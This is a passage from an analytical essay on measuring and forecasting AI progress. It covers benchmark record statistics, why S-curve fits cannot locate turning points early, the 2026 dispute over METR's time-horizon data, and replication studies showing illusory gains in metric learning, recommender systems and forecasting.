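Steady growth was the most common shape (ImageNet is one of the paper's examples), but more than half of the curves were clearly uneven.

The shapes don't show how large the gains are, because a rise of half a point fills the same height as a rise of 50 points. Many of the curves also show accuracy, which flattens even while errors keep halving, so Ott and colleagues' method would probably classify a perfect exponential fall in errors as stagnation. Even when progress really does stagnate, the cause may be that methods stopped improving, that researchers lost interest or that scores reached the ceiling.

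Steady progress can also look like a burst if several intermediate records are missing from the data. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers and estimated that Papers With Code had captured only about a third of all records.

The 241 bursts show that a flat record can start rising. However, those curves were flat before anyone had made much progress on the task, so they are weaker evidence about fields such as single-protein prediction, where scores flattened after a large rise.

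### How record improvements shrink

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, looked at the size of improvements. They started with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because some games have more than 50 successive world records. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks:

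$$\log\big(\sigma^{-1}(R_t) - \sigma^{-1}(R_{t+1})\big) = \alpha + \beta \log t + \varepsilon$$

Here $R_t$ is the error rate of the $t$-th record and $\sigma^{-1}$ converts it to log-odds, so the expression in the large brackets is the size of the next improvement. The parameter $\alpha$, which differs between benchmarks, sets the size of the first improvement, $\beta$ sets how fast later ones shrink, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. This is a power law because, apart from the random variation, the size of an improvement is proportional to $t^{\beta}$.

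The fitted $\beta$ was about −0.57. On a typical benchmark, the first improvement reduces the odds of an error by about 19%, and the tenth by 5% to 6%.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size from the rest of the data. The model's mean error was 16.93%, about 30% lower than the 24.04% error from forecasting no change. That forecast was easy to beat, since every hidden record was an improvement. A rival model in which improvements shrink exponentially had an error of 17.3%, too close to tell which model is right.

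Erdil and Sevilla conclude that benchmarks were far from their ceilings. If $\beta$ is above −1, the improvements shrink but their total still grows without limit. If it is below −1, the total approaches a fixed value. Speedrunning was close to the boundary, at −0.93. But no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, so the data could easily fail to show a ceiling that only matters later. Erdil and Sevilla expect a slowdown once scores approach the irreducible error.

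A typical benchmark in this dataset, which ends in 2021, was improving more slowly than exponentially, although individual benchmarks varied a lot. In the fitted model, the first four improvements on a benchmark reduce the odds of an error by about the same factor as the next nine. Erdil and Sevilla found that the time between records stayed constant or slowly lengthened, so the second reduction would take more than twice as long as the first. Under the working definition of sustained exponential improvement, it could take at most one and a half times as long.

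Large jumps were rare here too. Under the model, about one improvement in 50 is ten times as large as the recent ones. A single benchmark could go decades without one, but across hundreds of benchmarks one should occur nearly every year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise calls sudden large improvements in algorithms rare but impossible to rule out, and describes the evidence as highly limited.

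### Long waits and clusters

Records also tend to come in clusters. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, Formula 1 and AI (385 tasks), and measured time in attempts instead of years.

If every attempt were an independent random try, the $n$-th would be the best so far with probability $1/n$, and 10,000 attempts would produce only about ten records. If instead every attempt had the same chance of beating the record, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts. In all nine areas, the actual number of records grew faster than in the first case and slower than in the second. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the remaining wait usually was.

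Yin and Wang explain this with a model that mixes radical attempts, which replace every component of a solution at once, with incremental attempts, which change one component of the best existing solution. After each incremental success, the search moves on to another component. A new record therefore creates opportunities for small improvements, which come in quick succession until they become hard to find. AlexNet fits this model well, since five years of deeper and better-connected networks followed it.

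Pauses between records are thus normal, but a long pause is a reason to expect more waiting. The study counts records without measuring their size, so it can't show whether progress was exponential. Its AI data come from Papers With Code, as do the data used by Ott and colleagues and by Erdil and Sevilla, so the three studies may have the same gaps.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Progress can be exponential overall even if every method behind it levels off. Suppose each new method multiplies performance by $m$ and then stops improving, and that a new one arrives every $\Delta$ years. Performance then doubles on average every

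$$T = \Delta \cdot \frac{\ln 2}{\ln m} \text{ years}$$

| Gain from each method | Years between methods | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | 6 | 1.8 years |
| 3 times | 3 | 1.9 years |
| 3 times | 6 | 3.8 years |

If a method that improves performance tenfold arrives every three years, performance doubles about every 11 months. If such methods arrive half as often, the doubling time is twice as long. Smaller gains also lengthen the doubling time, so a threefold improvement every three years gives nearly the same growth as a tenfold improvement every six. If the gap between methods keeps lengthening, from three years to four, five and so on, growth is no longer exponential.

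Computer chips seem to have developed this way. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, divide the growth in transistors per square millimetre between 1959 and 2013 into six waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years means doubling every 33 months, which is also the rate Burg and Ausubel get by fitting a simple exponential to the years since 1973. During any of the flat periods, an observer could reasonably have concluded that Moore's law was over. (A model with six waves has many adjustable numbers, so some of the waves may be noise.)

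The airspeed record was a series of step changes that ended. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

Ge and colleagues prove what happens when the number of S-curves is fixed. They write performance at time $x$ as a product of $k$ curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

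$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\big)$$

This sum is roughly the number of curves that have not yet reached their inflection points. With five curves, performance first grows at a rate of 5. The rate drops to about 4 after the first inflection point, then to 3, 2 and 1, and approaches zero after the last. The theorem gives exact limits for each stage. Before the curves start to turn, growth is practically exponential. Once the last curve reaches its inflection point, performance can at most quadruple.

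The theorem shows that a series of S-curves can look exponential for a long time and still plateau. The plateau follows from the assumption that no further curve is multiplied in, so the theorem doesn't establish that any particular field will plateau. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say that we need knowledge of the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough. They also acknowledge that nobody has properly tested whether the contributions multiply.

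Multiplication is easy to justify for resource use. For example, the compute needed to generate one picture is the number of times the network runs multiplied by the operations per run. The number of runs has almost stopped falling, because it is already close to its minimum of one.

### Where recent steps came from

Several of the clearest gains of 2025 and 2026 came from new kinds of data. WeatherNext 3 used station measurements and satellite images that the usual weather dataset leaves out, and the robot policy π*0.6 learned from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. By contrast, models that predict RNA structure have few measured structures to learn from, and they made no apparent progress between 2022 and 2024.

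It is harder to find a recent step that came from a new architecture as important as residual connections or the transformer. A general-purpose network beat GenCast on most weather variables, which suggests specialised designs matter less than they once seemed to. Better training methods have mattered more than new architectures, as in the fast image generators, although the ideas behind those generators are years old.

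More compute still helps, as the scaling studies of weather models found. But some notable results needed little compute, such as Astra's forecasts and the play of the Stratego program Ataraxos. Compute may have contributed much more to the gains from Veo 2 to Veo 3, but the published tests don't separate the effects of compute, data and method.

Transfer from language models is the newest of the four sources. It contributed to SIMA 2's gains in 3D games in 2025 and to the proteins that general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI designed in 2026. The most direct comparison dates from 2023, when RT-2, which started from a web-trained network, succeeded nearly twice as often as RT-1 in unfamiliar conditions. RT-2's network was also much larger than RT-1's, so web training may not account for the whole gain.

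Ott and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used, spread from vision to language, and that transformers later spread the other way. Fields now borrow whole trained models from each other as well as designs. When a better language model comes out, a robotics laboratory can build on it without having made any advance in robotics.

### What follows if gains are borrowed

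Steady progress in one technology can appear as a sudden jump in a record previously held by another. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean. Once they could, the record for crossing speed jumped to reflect all those years of progress. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted it.

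Anticipating such jumps requires tracking general models before they set records. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, for example, is still behind the specialised tools at designing small binding proteins, so a chart of the best results would leave it out. If general models improve faster than specialised ones, they will eventually overtake them, and the field's record will then rise at the general models' pace.

If robots, game-playing agents and protein design all improve because language models do, their rising curves are not fully independent evidence of progress, and a slowdown in language models would affect all three. The gain from the first transfer may also be a one-off. A robot improves a great deal at once when it starts from a web-trained network, but later gains depend on whether newer networks are better at what robots need. Progress in language doesn't guarantee this, since models that do well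 on exam questions can still misread clocks.

Access to the best existing solution could also affect how often records are set. Yin and Wang compared programming contests in which everyone could see the best solution with periods in which solutions stayed secret, and found about 2.3 times as many records when the best solution was visible. In closed data-science contests, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts so far. If fields come to depend on models that a few companies keep private, progress may be slower and more concentrated in those companies, although contests are only a rough guide to research fields.

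## Fitting curves to find a turning point

Fitting an S-curve to a field's past progress to find the inflection point rarely predicts a slowdown before it is visible, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential.

### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

An exponential grows in proportion to its current size. The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, also has a damping term, which starts out tiny and eventually cancels the growth:

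$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ry \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = ry - \frac{r}{K}y^2$$

The solutions are

$$y = A e^{rt} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate, $A$ is the starting value, $K$ is the ceiling and $t_0$ is the inflection point, where $y$ is half of $K$. Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the S-curve is practically an exponential with $A = K e^{-rt_0}$. Early data can therefore determine $r$ and $A$, but not $K$ and $t_0$ separately. For example, $A$ stays the same if the ceiling is ten times higher and the inflection point comes 3.3 doubling times later.

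The S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a fraction of the exponential's value. That fraction is exactly $y/K$, the share of its ceiling that the S-curve has reached. The gap is 1% when the S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling and 50% at the inflection point.

Suppose someone measures a quantity once a year from year 0 to year 5, with a typical error of 10%. The table compares an exponential, $2^t$, with two S-curves, $1000/(1 + 999 \cdot 2^{-t})$ and $100/(1 + 106 \cdot 2.14^{-t})$.

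| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 48 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 95 |

Up to year 5, the two S-curves are never more than 7% apart, which is less than the typical error. By year 10, one is more than five times as high as the other. The lower curve has already reached 30% of its ceiling by year 5, but its slightly faster growth rate makes the bend hard to see.

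*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes forecasting an S-curve as estimating the strength of a damping term that may be invisible in the early data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) found that S-curves often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated noisy data from a known S-curve and refitted a curve as more points arrived. Even with more than 40 points, when the data had reached the nearly straight middle section, the fit was still wrong. It found the right curve only once the data began to level off.

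### Choosing a curve by its fit

An S-curve has three adjustable numbers and an exponential has two, so the S-curve can always fit at least about as well. Information criteria correct for this by charging for each extra number. The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

$L$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve, and $k$ is the number of parameters the fit adjusts. Lower scores are better. If two curves differ by $\Delta$ points, the worse one has $e^{-\Delta/2}$ times as much support as the better one. A gap of 1 point means 61% as much support, and a gap of 10 means less than 1%.

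In the example above, suppose the curve with the ceiling of 1,000 is the true one. With six measurements, it would score only about 1.4 points better on average than the curve with the ceiling of 100. The exponential would usually have a better AIC score than either, because the S-curve's third number improves the fit too little to offset AIC's penalty for including it. The true curve may therefore have a ceiling even when the exponential scores best.

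Real comparisons can be just as close. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-curve) and a straight line to the records on five language-model benchmarks, with 7 to 10 data points each. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model-comparison scores for the three fits were 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. The logistic curve scored best, but with so few data points the usual small-sample correction would penalise it by at least 17 points more than the straight line. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

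A good score also can't show what happens beyond the data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth to METR's data on language models. All four fitted about equally well, even on results left out of the fit, but those results came from the same period as the rest. On average, the exponential reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028 and a faster-than-exponential curve reached it ten months earlier, while the curve that levelled off almost never reached it.

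### The 2026 dispute over METR's data

The best-documented test of turning-point forecasts uses METR's time horizons, although these concern language models. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported one far in the future.

The two results differ largely because of what each fit minimised. For each model $i$, let $h_i$ be the measured horizon and $\hat h_i$ the curve's value:

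$$\text{METR: } \sum_i \big(\ln h_i - \ln \hat h_i\big)^2 \qquad \text{Ge and colleagues: } \sum_i \big(h_i - \hat h_i\big)^2$$

A 20% error counts equally for every model when the curve is fitted to logarithms, but far more for the latest models when it is fitted to raw times. METR estimated 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the fit. In raw times, a 20% error adds about 1.2 to the sum of squared errors for GPT-4 and about 1,200 for the newer model. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons happened to lie close to a straight line. Missing GPT-2's two seconds by a factor of ten barely changes the sum.

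The pattern of measurement uncertainty favours fitting curves to the logarithms of the times. Raw times would be the right choice if every measurement were uncertain by about the same number of minutes, but the uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the time measured. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the 95% intervals were 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, roughly a factor of two either way in both cases. Epoch AI also uses logarithms in its study of whether progress has accelerated.

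Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that this comparison was unfair. It scores both curves on raw times, which only the S-curve was designed to fit, and it uses the same data for fitting and testing.

They also built a fuller model that multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. It put the inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its path stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

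They considered continued exponential growth plausible and meant only to show how fragile the forecasts were. They partly succeeded. If changing the scale of the errors moves the inflection point from the distant future to the recent past, the data don't determine when it occurs. But that undermines their own date as much as METR's. The later conference version, *Position*, kept the disclaimer but changed the title from a question to the statement "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

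METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not using an S-curve. The first is that fitting only the left side of the curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes", which is right. The second is that an S-curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This is less convincing, since an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits exponential data almost perfectly, though it adds no useful information.

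### What later models did

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates for the record-setting models released on either side of June 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, so the simple S-curve would have levelled off at roughly 200 minutes. In December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, METR published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but the fit did not include that model.

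Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was well above 200 minutes. METR (2026) then examined how much the estimate depended on its modelling choices. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%, and leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it to about seven hours. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower it by 0 to 60%. None of these changes alone would bring it below 4.8 hours.

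The exponential forecast was too low as well. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one doubling every seven months would have given a time horizon of only about six hours by July 2026. The fuller model, which followed METR's trend until then, was also too low. METR's later estimates suggest that growth had sped up, with a doubling time of 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

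By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Because the tasks had changed, November's 27 hours is not directly comparable with February's 12. Calculating a doubling time from those two figures would give nearly eight months, which could be mistaken for a slowdown.

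*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute and could no longer grow so fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

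The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steadily improving series of models would move through that range quickly and then appear to slow down, which could easily look like an inflection point.

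Horizons measured on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing more slowly than the benchmark horizons. This is a serious reason to doubt that METR's trend describes practical work, but it doesn't support the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted that curve to the benchmark data.

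### Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander cited the dispute as the latest example of a long-standing mistake, which is to assume that a trend will end just when someone happens to analyse it. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon flatten out, and official energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, but both trends continued for years.

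He argues that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, as an engineer could work out the top speed of a ramjet. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old, and puts the chance of its ending within two years at 22%.

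To derive this figure, suppose a trend lasts $T$ years in total and we happen to look at it at a random moment, $a$ years after it began. The fraction $a/T$ is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next $s$ years if $T$ is less than $a + s$, which means that $a/T$ is greater than $a/(a+s)$. The probability is

$$P = 1 - \frac{a}{a+s} = \frac{s}{a+s} = \frac{2}{7+2} \approx 22\%$$

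This is the simplest case of a Pareto distribution, for which the general formula is

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{a}{a+s}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the median remaining time is seven years, but the mean is infinite. Alexander states the law as an average. If the mean remaining time is to be seven years, $\alpha$ has to be 2, and the chance rises to 40%. The starting date matters even more:

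| Start of the trend | Years by May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, $\alpha = 1$ | With $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% | 23% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% | 79% |

All three dates are defensible, and METR's data give some support to the last. If horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024, the trend has already changed once, and perhaps we should count its age from then. The law also applies to any change in the trend, including another acceleration.

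Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. The formula assumes we look at a trend at a random moment, but people tend to study a trend when it has become spectacular or seems to be faltering. His examples are all trends that outlasted predictions of their end. A list of correct predictions would look just as persuasive, and could include the airspeed record from his own essay or protein-structure scores, which flattened soon after 2020. To find out how often such predictions fail, someone would have to collect them before knowing the outcome.

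I find the argument more useful as a check on overconfidence than as a source of probabilities.

Predicting a turning point within a year or two requires a reason specific to the process, which a fitted curve doesn't provide.

### Shorter and noisier records

False alarms are even easier to produce outside language models. In the volunteers' data on Tesla's driving software, the distance between critical takeovers stayed flat from version 11 to version 12. An S-curve fitted then would have put the inflection point in the past, but the distance grew fivefold over the next two major releases. Borji's suggestion in 2020 that object detectors were levelling off was a similar false alarm.

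An upper limit on a score is enough to create a turning point. If a system's odds of success grow exponentially forever, its percentage score follows a logistic curve with an inflection point at 50%. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was already 63%, so by this test, image recognition had passed its turning point by the time deep learning arrived.

Measurement error largely determines how soon a real slowdown becomes visible. Suppose a quantity doubles every year until its growth rate suddenly halves, and researchers measure it twice a year. If each measurement could be off by a factor of two, as with METR's horizons, they need about eight measurements on each side of the change to detect it at the usual 95% level. That means waiting about four years. If the measurements are accurate to within 10%, three on each side are enough, or about a year and a half. (This assumes independent errors and a known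 date for the change, so real cases would usually take longer.)

Few records in these fields come close to that standard. The CASP contest is held only every two years, with new proteins each time, and robotics laboratories rarely repeat the same test. Weather forecasting comes much closer, because ECMWF scores forecasts every day by fixed rules. Simple counts, such as Waymo's driverless mileage, are better still. The recent slowdown in that mileage's growth was clear without curve fitting, although mileage doesn't measure how well the cars drive.

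Independent evidence about the ceiling can replace years of waiting. If $K$ is known, the early data are enough to calculate the inflection point:

$$t_0 = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{K}{A}$$

If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, the inflection point comes after 6.6 years with a ceiling of 100 and after ten years with a ceiling of 1,000. The calculation still assumes that growth follows a logistic curve. The ceiling also has to come from something other than the fit, such as a physical limit or a check of the benchmark's labels.

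## Testing for exhaustion without extrapolating

Researchers can look for signs of exhaustion in a field's present state instead of predicting when its progress will slow. They can estimate how much of the remaining error is removable, rerun old methods as carefully as new ones, test systems on fresh data, and compare gains with the effort behind them. Relying on any one of these tests can be misleading.

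### Estimating how much error is left

The best way to find out how much error can be removed is to measure the best achievable accuracy separately, as annotators did by relabelling ImageNet. Many fields have no such measurement. In time-series forecasting, for example, a network predicts future values of quantities such as electricity demand from past ones, and nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast would be. On ETT, a standard set of readings from electricity transformers, new models cut the error by 15% in 2022, 7.8% in 2023, 3.9% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025.

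Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, tried to estimate the limit from the data:

1. They cut each series into short windows, measured the strength of the cycles in each window, and calculated how much this mixture varied from window to window. They called the result the series' complexity, $C$.
2. They trained five leading models on each of 940 series and kept the lowest error for each series.
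3. They fitted a curve to the results, $\text{error} \approx e^{0.0053\,C} - 1$.

Almost every series in ETT and three other popular benchmarks had an error below the curve, so Wang and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks had probably reached their limits. Many series in a fifth benchmark, on road traffic, still had errors above the curve.

However, the curve shows what current models typically achieve on a series of a given complexity, which may not be the best possible. If all five models had the same weakness, the estimated limit would reflect it, and a field that had run out of improvements would look like one that had reached the true limit.

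It is easier to check whether a benchmark still separates the best systems. The largest study of this concerns language models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the uncertainty in their difference due to the limited number of questions. An index $S$ near 1 means the top models are practically indistinguishable. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

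Age and test-set size were the factors most consistently linked to saturation, with older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets more saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

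The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller SE and therefore a lower index, even if the scores are the same. To limit this, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For the five best ImageNet scores given earlier, which run from 90.45% to 92.4%, the index is 0.58 with the square root of the number of photographs and practically zero with the full 50,000. Neither figure accounts for wrong labels, which don't average out as a test gets larger.

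Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems are just as hard to tell apart but still far from the ceiling. An exhausted field would show stagnation, but their index can't distinguish it from saturation because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling.

### Rerunning old methods with equal tuning

A field can also set records every year without making progress, if researchers tune their own new methods carefully and the old ones badly. Tuning means choosing the settings that training doesn't determine, such as the size of each weight adjustment. A fair comparison uses the same network, data and number of tuning attempts for every method.

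*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) did this for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar pictures close together so that a program can search for them. Papers often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from the 2000s. The three researchers tested 13 training rules published between 2006 and 2019. They used the same standard network and the same automated search for good settings for each rule, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table shows how often the first search result was of the right kind.

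| Pictures | Network before metric learning | 2006 method | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Thirteen years of new methods had cut the error by about a fifth on cars, by less on products and not at all on birds. The best results on cars and products came from two rules designed for recognising faces, which metric-learning papers had consistently left out of their comparisons.

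Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing methods under unequal conditions. Many papers copied poor scores for the old methods from a flawed 2016 implementation. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than the methods it was compared with. Even before any metric learning, replacing GoogLeNet with the network Musgrave and colleagues used raises the score on birds from 41% to 51%.

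Equal-tuning comparisons that hold the network fixed leave out the improvement in image search that came from better networks. The fixed conditions can also be unfair to particular methods. One method that did poorly in the main test caught up with the others on bird images when the network trained on 256 images at a time instead of 32.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 deep-learning methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven. Simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had chosen, often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, a neural method's top five suggestions included an item the user had chosen 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded 54% of the time. The seventh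 method clearly beat the simple ones, but not always a well-tuned linear model from 2011. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 deep-learning methods.

The original comparison slightly favoured the simple methods, because the team retuned them but ran the neural ones with their developers' published settings. The datasets were also small, often with only a few hundred thousand ratings, so the results may not apply to companies with far more data.

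*There are no Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models on 14 datasets, tuning them all in the same way. The developers of some of these models had reported winning over 85% of their comparisons. In the paper's 2025 version, the models' average ranks ranged from 2.93 to 3.21; five equally good models would each average 3. The lowest-ranked model, a simple linear one, was only slightly behind. Tuning alone cut its error in one weather test by 15%, as much as the best yearly gain on ETT.

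Replications since then have mostly found the same problems:

- Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, tested four recommenders from 2023 and 2024 that use diffusion. At least one older method matched or beat each of them.
- *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found that none of the papers it examined had shared the code for the older methods in its comparisons.
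- *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that carefully tuned linear regression beat many deep forecasters, and even some popular models pretrained on large collections of series.

Some comparisons did find improvement. Benigni and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which some graph neural networks beat older recommenders on certain datasets. In metric learning, *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reports a new method that clearly beat all earlier ones on birds and cars under the rules Musgrave and colleagues proposed.

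These replications come from fields, such as fluid simulation, where critics already suspected a problem, so they can't show how common the problem is across deep learning. AlexNet, by contrast, won a contest in which rival teams had tuned their own entries.

### Testing on fresh data

Thousands of researchers have tuned their networks on the same ImageNet photographs. The networks could have overfitted, coming to suit those photographs without getting better at recognising objects in general.

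Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) tested this by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same instructions. They then ran old and new classifiers on the new photographs.

| Classifier | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop in points |
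|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

(This AlexNet is a single network without the contest entry's refinements, so its score is lower than the one given earlier.)

The drop was large. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

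$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

To explain the drop, they divided it into three parts. Let $A$ be a network's measured accuracy on a test set, and $A^*$ its accuracy on an unlimited supply of photographs of the same kind:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - A^*_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(A^*_{\text{old}} - A^*_{\text{new}})}_{\text{harder photographs}} + \underbrace{(A^*_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}$$

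With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one point either way. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. If overfitting explained most of the remaining gap between old and new scores, later networks should have improved less on the new photographs than on the old, because they followed more years of tuning on the old ones.

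The new photographs were therefore probably just harder. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs. This is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet up to 2018 was real, although its size depends on which photographs are used to measure it. The error fell by a factor of 2.5 on the old photographs but only 2.0 on the new ones.

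The argument assumes that overfitting grows with time. If all the networks had overfitted by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would look much the same. New photographs from the same source also can't show whether networks have become too specialised in that kind of picture. The experiment covers only past gains, so someone would have to repeat it with newer networks to learn whether progress continued. The CASP protein contest and daily weather forecasts avoid this problem because every round brings new proteins or new weather.

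### Comparing gains with effort

Even real gains may be getting harder to achieve. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research produces:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

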